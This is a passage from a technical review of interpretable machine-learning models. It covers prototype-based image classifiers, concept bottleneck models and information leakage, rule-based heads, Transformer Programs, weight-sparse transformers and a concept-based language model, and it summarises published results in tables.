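Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers, and let every layer mix information from all the patches. This mixing makes it harder to say what any one number refers to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, considers convolutional networks better suited to rule extraction because their filters detect local visual features. It describes NeSyFOLD, a system that records each filter in the last convolutional layer as on or off and learns rules from the results. One rule classifies a room as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink.

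Researchers have nevertheless added decision trees to transformers. *ViT-NeT* (2022) passes the transformer's patches to a tree for the final classification, and *ViTree* (Lao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects informative patches step by step along a single path through the tree. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) argues that ViT-NeT uses the transformer only to extract features, so most of the interpretability comes from the added tree. The same is true of the hybrids built on convolutional networks, and a transformer's features are no easier to interpret than theirs.

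Two papers from 2025 define the meaning of the intermediate steps in advance. *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (2025) makes the transformer rate predefined attributes of a medical image and bases the classification on them, though it doesn't use a decision tree. In *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), a language model writes the tree as a series of questions in plain English, and a person corrects it. A model that handles both pictures and text then answers the questions one at a time. The tree for traffic signs has 65 nodes, and its first question is about the sign's shape. If the sign is a triangle, the next question is whether it has an exclamation mark. A reader can check each answer against the picture, but the model that gives the answers is still a black box.

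## Prototypes and named concepts as the conditions of rules

Someone who reads the rule "if the bird has a red chest and a black wing, predict a scarlet tanager" needs to know what counts as a red chest in the model. The image trees in the previous section mostly tested features that had no names or were named only after training. Researchers have tried two ways to make the conditions readable from the start. One is to base each condition on an example, a piece of a training picture that the new picture resembles. The other is to train a network to detect properties that people named in advance.

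Most of the tests use CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, many of which differ only in details such as a stripe near the eye.

### Classifying by likeness to stored examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. Anyone can check the decision by looking at that stored case. But comparing photographs pixel by pixel works as badly as testing single pixels in a decision tree.

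Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, compare parts of pictures instead, using the features of a convolutional network. Their model, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), turns a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell by a list of 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total. For each one, the model finds the cell with the smallest distance d to the prototype and computes a similarity score

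s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. In one example, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.45 against a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is 0.0001, the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31.

The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products for each species. The model predicts the species with the highest total. A picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, scored 6.50 for the head and 4.39 for the wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.89 points to that species' total.

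Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the features and the prototypes together. One term in the loss pulls at least one cell of each training picture towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. A prototype is still a list of numbers that need not match any real picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same species. The reader can then look at that part of the picture, and the model uses the same cell's numbers in all later comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a sufficiently confident correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little. The last stage refits the weights and pushes most of the negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning by elimination, such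 as "it doesn't look like a sparrow, so it must be a wren".

The table gives accuracy on CUB for six base networks, with and without prototypes.

| Base network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Rudin, one of the inventors of ProtoPNet, was therefore roughly right that prototype networks match the networks they are based on, though the best ordinary networks lose two or three points of accuracy when converted. Chen and colleagues got these results on pictures cropped to the bird, using boxes that come with the dataset. On uncropped pictures, three of the ProtoPNets were between 72.7% and 75.7% accurate, four to six points lower than on cropped ones. Adding together the class scores of three networks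 raised accuracy on cropped pictures to 84.8%, but it also gave readers 6,000 prototypes to examine.

### A tree with a prototype at each node

Even the 2,000 prototypes of a single network are too many to compare with a picture by hand. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2021), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arrange prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoTree. Each node asks whether its prototype is present anywhere in the picture, and the probability of "yes" is

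p = e^(−d)

where d is again the distance between the prototype and the nearest cell. A perfect match gives 1, and a distance of 0.69 gives 0.5.

In one of their trees, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to the leaf for the scarlet tanager. Suppose a picture's distances from these three prototypes are 0.1, 0.2 and 2. The probabilities of a red chest and a black wing are then 0.90 and 0.82, and the probability that the stripe is absent is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. The leaf's share of the prediction is the product of these three probabilities, about 0.64. The other leaves get the rest, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, so gradient descent can train the tree. The tree can use a missing stripe as evidence, and different species can share a prototype.

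A tree for CUB starts with nine levels and 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either predict one species or hardly favour any. Removing the undecided leaves reduces the number of prototypes to about 202 without changing the accuracy. Nauta and colleagues then project the prototypes onto training pictures, as ProtoPNet does. If the tree follows only the path to the most probable leaf, it makes the same prediction as the full calculation for 99.9% of test pictures. The average path has 8.3 prototypes and the longest has nine.

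ProtoTree scored 82.2% on the bird dataset CUB, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but it had the advantage of a larger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. ProtoPNet used ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection. On a dataset of cars, where both started from ImageNet, ProtoTree led by only 86.6% to 86.1%, and three ProtoPNets together beat three ProtoTrees by 91.4% to 90.3%. ProtoTree's clearer advantage is that it needs a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. Five trees together reached 87.2% on CUB, close to the 87.5% of the best ordinary network in the comparison, and a reader would have at most 45 prototypes to check for each picture.

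The printed tree also shows where the model relies on the background. One node separates grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training pictures usually have sky or water around them. A path for a white-breasted nuthatch includes a patch of sky. A reader who sees the green leaf can suspect that the model will fail on a tern in front of a bush, just as a doctor can notice the asthma rule.

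Nauta and colleagues call the tree fully simulatable. A person can follow eight answers to a leaf, but the answers come from a deep network, so someone who answered the questions by eye might reach a different leaf. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear why the model rates a picture as similar to a prototype, and that the prototypes near the top of the tree are often the hardest to interpret, probably because a single patch there has to split all the species into two groups.

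### What looks alike to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network's similarity scores match people's judgments of which patches look alike. They tested whether patches that look alike to people get high similarity scores, and whether patches with high scores look alike to people.

In one experiment, researchers took a picture in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. They then used gradient descent to change the brightness of some pixels by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for people to see. After the change, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. In the examples they show, the predicted species stayed correct while the explanation became absurd. They could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes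 in 99.5% of 200 pictures with ResNet-18 and in 93% with ResNet-34.

Ordinary photographs don't contain such specially designed noise, so the experiment doesn't show that everyday explanations are wrong. The other experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, which people can barely tell from the originals, and trained new networks. These classified 80–82% of test pictures correctly when the pictures of the same species were compressed, but only 45–50% when no pictures were. The networks had learned to recognize traces of compression, but their explanations still only matched heads with heads and wings with wings. A medical model could make the same mistake if most pictures of one disease came from a hospital that used a different file format.

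Both problems have partial remedies. Randomly compressing training pictures of all species made the similarity scores more stable and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures within two points of the original networks'. But this works only if someone anticipates compression. Training on pictures with added noise reduced the success rate of the stomach attack to 34% for ResNet-18 and 27% for ResNet-34, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

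### Can people use the explanations?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation with 950 online participants, 50 for each study. They used CUB and hid the species names, so that people who knew little about birds had to rely on the explanations. Besides the two prototype models, they tested BagNet, which classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches, and Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the regions most important to an ordinary network.

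In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw four candidate predictions, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. The last column covers only pictures the model had classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right choice out of four |
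|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method, did best in the second task, although the other three models were designed to be interpretable. But when the ordinary network it explained was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM's explanations did no better than chance.

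The ProtoTree participants didn't see the whole tree, because pilot studies had shown that it overwhelmed people. They saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes and made those two decisions themselves. If the two decisions were independent and equally hard, a score of 33.8% means that people chose the correct branch about 58% of the time at each node, since 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with trees doesn't explain the low score. The gap that Hoffmann and colleagues described is a more likely cause. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either.

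Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that experts in the subject would make a better test. They also left out ProtoPNet's weights and similarity scores to make the task manageable. The similarity ratings don't depend much on knowledge of birds, though an ornithologist with more time might do better. If it takes an expert to judge whether two patches look alike, the model loses much of the appeal of "this looks like that".

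### Newer prototype models

The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, the sum depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The experiments cast doubt only on the third reason, and most newer work tries to make it hold.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds information to each prototype about which visual property, such as colour or shape, mattered most for the match. A reader could then tell whether a wing matched because of its stripes or its blue colour. But this information is a second explanation, so it can be wrong in the ways that post-hoc explanations can.

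Other researchers change the training. According to *OPAL* (2026), PIP-Net trains prototypes, without labels, to respond to the same kind of object part in different pictures, and uses only a few of them for each class. LucidPPN separates colour from shape within the model, but needs another network to find the parts first. OPAL replaces ProtoPNet's several training stages with one. Better-organized prototypes should be easier to recognize, but experiments like HIVE are needed to test whether people agree with the matches.

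Prototypes can also serve as conditions in explicit rules. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) extracts if-then rules from the features of an existing model for images of the digestive tract. It keeps several prototypes for each class, because a single average would poorly represent an "abnormal" class that combines very different findings. The rules are short and readable, but each condition still depends on the underlying model's measure of similarity.

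### Predicting named concepts first

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs with names, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build models that work in two steps. A network g predicts the named concepts from a picture x, and a second model f, the head, predicts the outcome from the concepts alone:

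ŷ = f(g(x))

"Concept Bottleneck Models" resizes a layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit for each concept, and penalizes every unit that doesn't match its concept. Only the training pictures need concept labels. The bird model uses 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and its head is a logistic regression. The knee model uses ten concepts.

A user can correct the concepts. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact in the X-ray, she can set that concept to zero, and the head recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose substantially above that of an ordinary network.

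They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the head learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts the finished network predicts. Joint training adjusts both models together to minimize the outcome error plus λ times the concept error.

| Training | Wrong species (birds) | Wrong concepts (birds) | Typical error in the grade (knees) |
|---|---|---|---|
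| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by two to seven points. The drop was smallest with joint training, in which learning to predict species also influences the concepts.

### Rules as the head of the model

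The head can be a set of rules. *LogicCBMs* (2025) inserts a layer that learns which concepts to pair and which logic gate to apply to each pair, so it can express conditions such as "red wing and not a long beak". The prediction depends on these combinations.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared this head with FLARE, their additive rule learner, and several others. They used CUB, with 200 species, and Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion pictures with five groups of diagnoses and 12 concepts from a dermatologists' checklist. They trained some heads on the true concepts and others on a network's predictions, and tested all of them on predicted concepts. The scores are macro-F1.

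| Head | Birds, trained on true concepts | Birds, trained on predictions | Skin, trained on true concepts | Skin, trained on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 44.27 | 43.93 | 35.06 | 45.35 |
| Logistic regression | 45.53 | 43.58 | 39.53 | 36.52 |
| LogicCBM | 40.41 | 38.50 | 32.97 | 28.77 |
| RRL | 29.92 | 28.52 | 36.65 | 28.10 |
| NeuRules | 19.29 | 23.04 | 33.94 | 26.21 |
| RL-Net | 3.28 | 3.84 | 34.01 | 26.25 |
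| GradTree | 3.64 | 2.81 | 32.64 | 30.44 |

On the birds, FLARE and logistic regression are about equally accurate, since the 0.35-point gap between them in the second column is smaller than the variation between runs. Several of the other rule learners can't handle hundreds of classes. Using rules for a readable head therefore doesn't improve accuracy on the birds, although logistic regression isn't easy to read here, because it has 22,400 weights for 112 concepts and 200 species.

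In the skin results, FLARE scores nearly nine points higher than logistic regression when both are trained on predicted concepts, but more than four points lower when both are trained on true ones. Training on predicted concepts instead of true ones raises FLARE's own score by ten points. Predicted concepts are less accurate, but the head receives them in use, so it helps if the head learns how reliable each one is. The predicted scores may also contain information about the diagnosis that the true concepts don't.

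### When a score says more than its name

Information of this second kind is called leakage. Suppose a network has to distinguish whimbrels from curlews, and one of its concepts is "curved beak". Both birds have curved beaks, so the true concept can't separate them. But the network's score for the concept is 0.9 for curlews and 0.7 for whimbrels, because it also responds to the pattern on the head. The label predictor learns to predict "curlew" above 0.8 and "whimbrel" below. The model is then always right, but its explanation cites the curve of the beak when the head pattern is what separates the two birds.

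A birdwatcher checking a picture of a whimbrel sees that the beak is certainly curved, so she raises the score for a curved beak from 0.7 to 1. Her correction is accurate, but it changes the prediction from the right species to the wrong one.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes this as task leakage, which occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the outcome. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two birds are equally common, the true concept contains no information about the species, while the score contains one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Inter-concept leakage is the same effect between concepts, for instance when the score for the beak contains more information about the colour of the wings than the real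 beak does.

Rounding the scores to yes or no would stop the leakage in the example, because 0.9 and 0.7 both become "yes". Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* why this often isn't enough on CUB. The people who labelled the pictures made many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues replaced each picture's labels with the majority vote for its species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of sight. Each species then has its own fixed pattern of 112 answers. A network can recognize the species from anything in the picture and then output that species' pattern. All its concepts will be "correct", and the head only has to translate the pattern back into the species.

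The majority labels agree with the labels for individual pictures in only about 82% of cases. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a network can score well above that only by predicting concepts that aren't visible in the picture. Koh and colleagues' networks got about 97% of the concepts right, so their accuracy is partly evidence that they had learned the species rather than the concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the labels for individual pictures. The best classifier predicted the species correctly 37.5% of the time, although many bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. Each picture's labels come from a single person and contain errors, and a network may detect shades of a colour that a yes-or-no label can't record. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used these labels too, which helps explain why their scores are far below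 the accuracy Koh and colleagues reported.

### Measuring leakage

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how much more information, on average, a predicted concept carries about the outcome than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, scored 0.098. ECBM, another model, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the picture and not from its concepts, so a low score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the prediction. Each result comes from a single training run.

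Saralajew and colleagues use a more direct test, in which they freeze a model's concept scores and train a new classifier to predict the species from them. The classifier was right in 72% of cases when the scores came from a ResNet-50 that could use the whole picture. When they came from a network that computes each score from one small patch, it was right in 43%, which is close to what the human labels support. Most of the additional information in the ResNet-50's scores had apparently come from other parts of the picture. Concept embedding models partly bypass their concept scores. The scores alone weren't enough to reconstruct these models' predictions, because the missing information about the species was in the longer lists.

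Another test is to cover the part of the bird that a concept describes. If the score for "red wing" stays the same when the wing is covered, the network must be using something else. Saralajew and colleagues found that the scores of concept embedding models barely changed. They cite an earlier study by Raman and others in which covering either the relevant part or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

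### Proposed remedies

Some researchers penalize leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a method with such a penalty halved the error in the concepts but reduced task leakage by only about 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. Scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed by class early in training and nearly merged later. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty doesn't target it.

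*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concepts carry about the picture while preserving what they carry about the outcome. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy for six kinds of bottleneck model on three datasets, including CUB. Saralajew and colleagues' audit makes the higher accuracy hard to interpret, because a model can become more accurate on CUB by putting more information about the species into its concepts. Preserving information about the outcome doesn't by itself ensure that the information fits the concept's name.

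Restricting each score to a small patch removes much of the leakage, but the score may rely on the wrong patch. When Saralajew and colleagues trained local networks on the majority labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the head. One would expect this if every picture of a species has the same labels and the head is the easiest way to recognize the species. Joint training also recovered some of the lost accuracy, but made the concepts less accurate.

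Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model may need some leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that CUB is such a case. A bird model restricted to what the labels express would get more than half of the species wrong. Adding concepts, such as the head pattern that separates the whimbrel from the curlew, would help, but somebody has to think of them and label thousands of pictures. A developer who accepts leakage instead should at least test how much of the accuracy depends on it, because a user who corrects "curved beak" will assume that the score is about the beak.

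## Language models built from readable parts

Nobody has a list of properties for everything people write about like the few hundred properties birdwatchers can use to tell most species apart. Single words also make poor conditions for rules, because "bank" means one thing next to "river" and another next to "loan". Current language models mostly handle this with transformers, which treat tokens (words or pieces of words) much as vision transformers treat the patches of a picture. In each layer, attention heads mix information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An ordinary head passes on a weighted average that may cover hundreds of tokens, so a person can rarely say what the numbers in it mean.

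### Turning a transformer into a program

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer so that software can rewrite it as a Python program after training. The model stores all its information about a token in named variables, each with a few possible values. It starts with only two, the token itself and its position. Each head reads some of the existing variables and adds a new one without changing the others.

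A head also follows a discrete matching rule. For each value of one variable, the rule gives exactly one value of another variable to search for. The head finds the nearest token that has this value and copies a third variable from it. If no token matches, the head copies from a marker at the start of the text.

One of their programs has only two heads. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the program has to output the number that followed that letter earlier. For the string b3c4a3c, the answer is 4.

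| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| New variable from the first head | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The first head's rule matches each position after the first with the one before it, and the head copies the previous token into the new variable. The second head's rule matches the token c with a c in the new variable. The token at position 7 is c, and the only c in the bottom row is at position 4, so the head copies the token at that position, which is also 4. In the string d2c4a2b, no b appears in the bottom row, so the second head has no match and the program outputs "unknown". The program was right on the whole test set.

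A person would write the first rule as "the position before this one". The learned rule instead lists the positions one by one, and in the printed code position 9 points to the start of the string rather than to position 8. This mistake is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head uses only the entries for numbers. But the program has no rule for position 10.

Friedman and colleagues train these choices with gradient descent. Each head starts with a mixture of variables, and they lower a temperature until the head reads only one, much as NeuRules does with rule lists. They also add random noise so that training can sample other choices.

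Larger programs also contain heads that count matching tokens, and feed-forward layers that work as lookup tables. Each table reads two variables, so if both have eight possible values, it needs 64 entries. At the end, every variable adds points to each possible output, and the program picks the output with the highest total. This last step is an additive model, like FLARE, and its weights remain ordinary decimal numbers.

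### Accuracy and length of the programs

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven small tasks on strings of up to eight tokens, or up to 16 for the two bracket tasks. In the bracket tasks, the program labels each position T if the brackets up to there are balanced, P if they could still become balanced, and F if they can't. Accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct. The last column gives each program's length after software has merged and removed unnecessary code.

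| Task | Example | Accuracy | Lines of Python | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | abbc → cbba | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token | abbc → 1221 | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the tokens that are equally frequent | abbc → 2112 | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Order tokens by frequency | abbc → bac | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check one type of bracket |()) → PTPTF | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
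| Check two types of bracket | ({})(} → PPPTPF | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

At 635 lines, the program is long for a task that Python can do with one built-in command, although the count includes some general-purpose functions. The programs are long partly because they combine many rough rules. In a smaller sorting program, one head searches the string for a 1 when the program fills the first two places of the output, and for a 4 when it fills the third to sixth. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 near the beginning, which is a sensible guess but not a method for sorting.

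Training can produce a poor program even when a better one exists. A short program with two heads and one lookup table can reverse a string of any length. When trained from random starting values, a model with this design got only about 24% of tokens right on strings of up to 16 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues set the heads' rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. Leaving just one of these settings to training often lowered accuracy sharply. For example, accuracy was at most 20% when the model had to learn which variables the second head should read.

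Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the seven tasks. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, where the programs' built-in counting heads probably help. The gap grew when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16. In the hardest case, the Transformer Program's accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower.

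They also tried real text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The first task was to label the names of people, places and organizations in news reports, and the others were to classify short texts. The simple baseline gives each word its most common label in the first task and uses word counts in the others. The first row shows the F1 score, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
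|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news reports | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The program performs about as well as the ordinary transformer here, but word counts do almost as well as either on the last three tasks, so those tasks hardly require a transformer. Both networks were small, and neither had to generate text.

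The programs for real text are also harder to read. The news program describes each word by four variables with 32 values each, and training determines which words share a value. One value covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", and another covers Toronto, Baltimore, Boston and the surname Akram. A head copies one of these variables from the previous word, so the program can learn that a word after "at" is more likely to be a place. The code shows exactly how this happens, but a reader has to guess what each value means from the list of words that share it.

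### When most tokens are right and most answers are wrong

Three years later, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke still used small tasks in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026). They trained 2,160 programs on the original seven tasks and two kinds of addition, and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was correct. The first two numeric columns show results for the best programs from this search, and the last shows results after they changed the training data and, in most cases, the model.

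| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Check two types of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Order tokens by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Addition, up to two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |
| Addition with a letter marking each digit | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% |

(The 57.6% is the score of the smooth model, before conversion into code, on a test set with more ties.)

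Even a perfect test score didn't guarantee a correct program. A counting program that scored 100% on the test output six for a string of seven 4s. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that the program had counted the 4s correctly but could not output seven, because no training example had needed that answer. They ran a similar program on all 335,922 strings of up to seven tokens and found 42 errors, all on strings in which a token appeared six or seven times. After they added such strings to the training data, five retrained models answered every string correctly.

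Automated checking found these errors, and one could run every string through an ordinary network as well. Reading the code added the reason for the seven-4s error, which pointed to a way to fix it. This worked less well for ordering tokens by frequency. Given the string 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. For the second place, it calculated these scores:

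| Source of points | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct count of the 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The count was correct, but its weights favoured 4. Without it, the program would have output 3, the right answer. This explains one error completely, yet Lee and colleagues could not work out the general method of the program, which has 96 heads and lookup tables and more than 2,000 lines of code. After the changes to training, a new program output 4, 1, 1 for the same string because another correct count had the wrong weights.

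These programs have the same discretisation gap as rule learners. Partway through training on addition, one smooth model got 90.5% of answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2%. Sharpening the choices gradually helped, but the run still ended at 56.1%. On counting equally frequent tokens, all five smooth models exceeded 99.8%, but only one kept a perfect score to the end.

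More data and a newer method didn't solve the problem. For ordering by frequency, when Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 training examples instead of 20,000, the average share of correct tokens fell from 81.8% to 69.2%. With their own implementation of a 2025 method called Adaptive Transformer Programs, it was 65.0%.

Some tasks also fit the design poorly. Lee and colleagues' handwritten solution for ordering by frequency needs a table with roughly N^V entries for strings of N tokens from a vocabulary of V. With N = 8, the table has about 262,000 entries for V = 6 and 69 billion for V = 12, while the news program has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They don't claim that this is the smallest solution.

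### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) keep the usual architecture but set most of the weights to zero. The result resembles a tree or a set of rules only in its sparsity, since each unit has few connections, just as each question in a readable tree uses few columns.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually reduce the number they keep during the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. The models learn to predict Python code generated by other OpenAI models.

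To test whether the models had become easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task while every other unit is frozen at its average value. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right choice. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well overall. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

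The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second unit from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

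Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 50 give only 0.04, the same as one among 25. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a very long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence that researchers understand a model than a plausible label on a unit.

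Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in this detail, choosing them because they looked simple. Each took about a day. A reader who didn't already know the task would have many more connections to examine. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. In Lipton's terms, a person can simulate one of these circuits but not the whole model.

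*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary transformers. Its comparisons include Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. This brings the sparse models closer to being decomposable, though millions of explained weights would still be too many for anyone to put together by hand.

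Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. At the same total size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. A larger model can improve both, but they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better software could reduce the computation somewhat, but graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

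They therefore also try to use sparse models to study ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside an existing transformer with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary transformer, it became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about whether a line of code should end with a colon. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, so its fidelity to the ordinary transformer matters again.

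### An eight-billion-parameter model with named concepts

The largest of these models, Steerling-8B, applies the concept bottleneck from the previous section to general text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It comes from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters, and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. To get concept labels for so much text, the company built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained an annotator to mark which concepts occur in each passage.

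The concepts sit between the transformer and the final layer that scores possible tokens. The score of a token y is

ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + ρ(y)

where each φ is the contribution of one concept and ρ is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the text is "The referee awarded a", and the model scores the word "penalty". If "football" contributes 2.0, "law" 0.3 and the remainder 0.9, the total is 3.2. A user who switches off "football" lowers the score to 1.2, and can calculate this in advance.

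Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They report that it comes within about 10% of those models' average benchmark score. We can't tell from this comparison how much the concepts reduce performance, because the amount of training differs as well. Their series of smaller models, trained with and without concepts on different amounts of computation, is a fairer test. In that series, the concepts caused a small loss of performance that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them. The company made all of these measurements on its own product.

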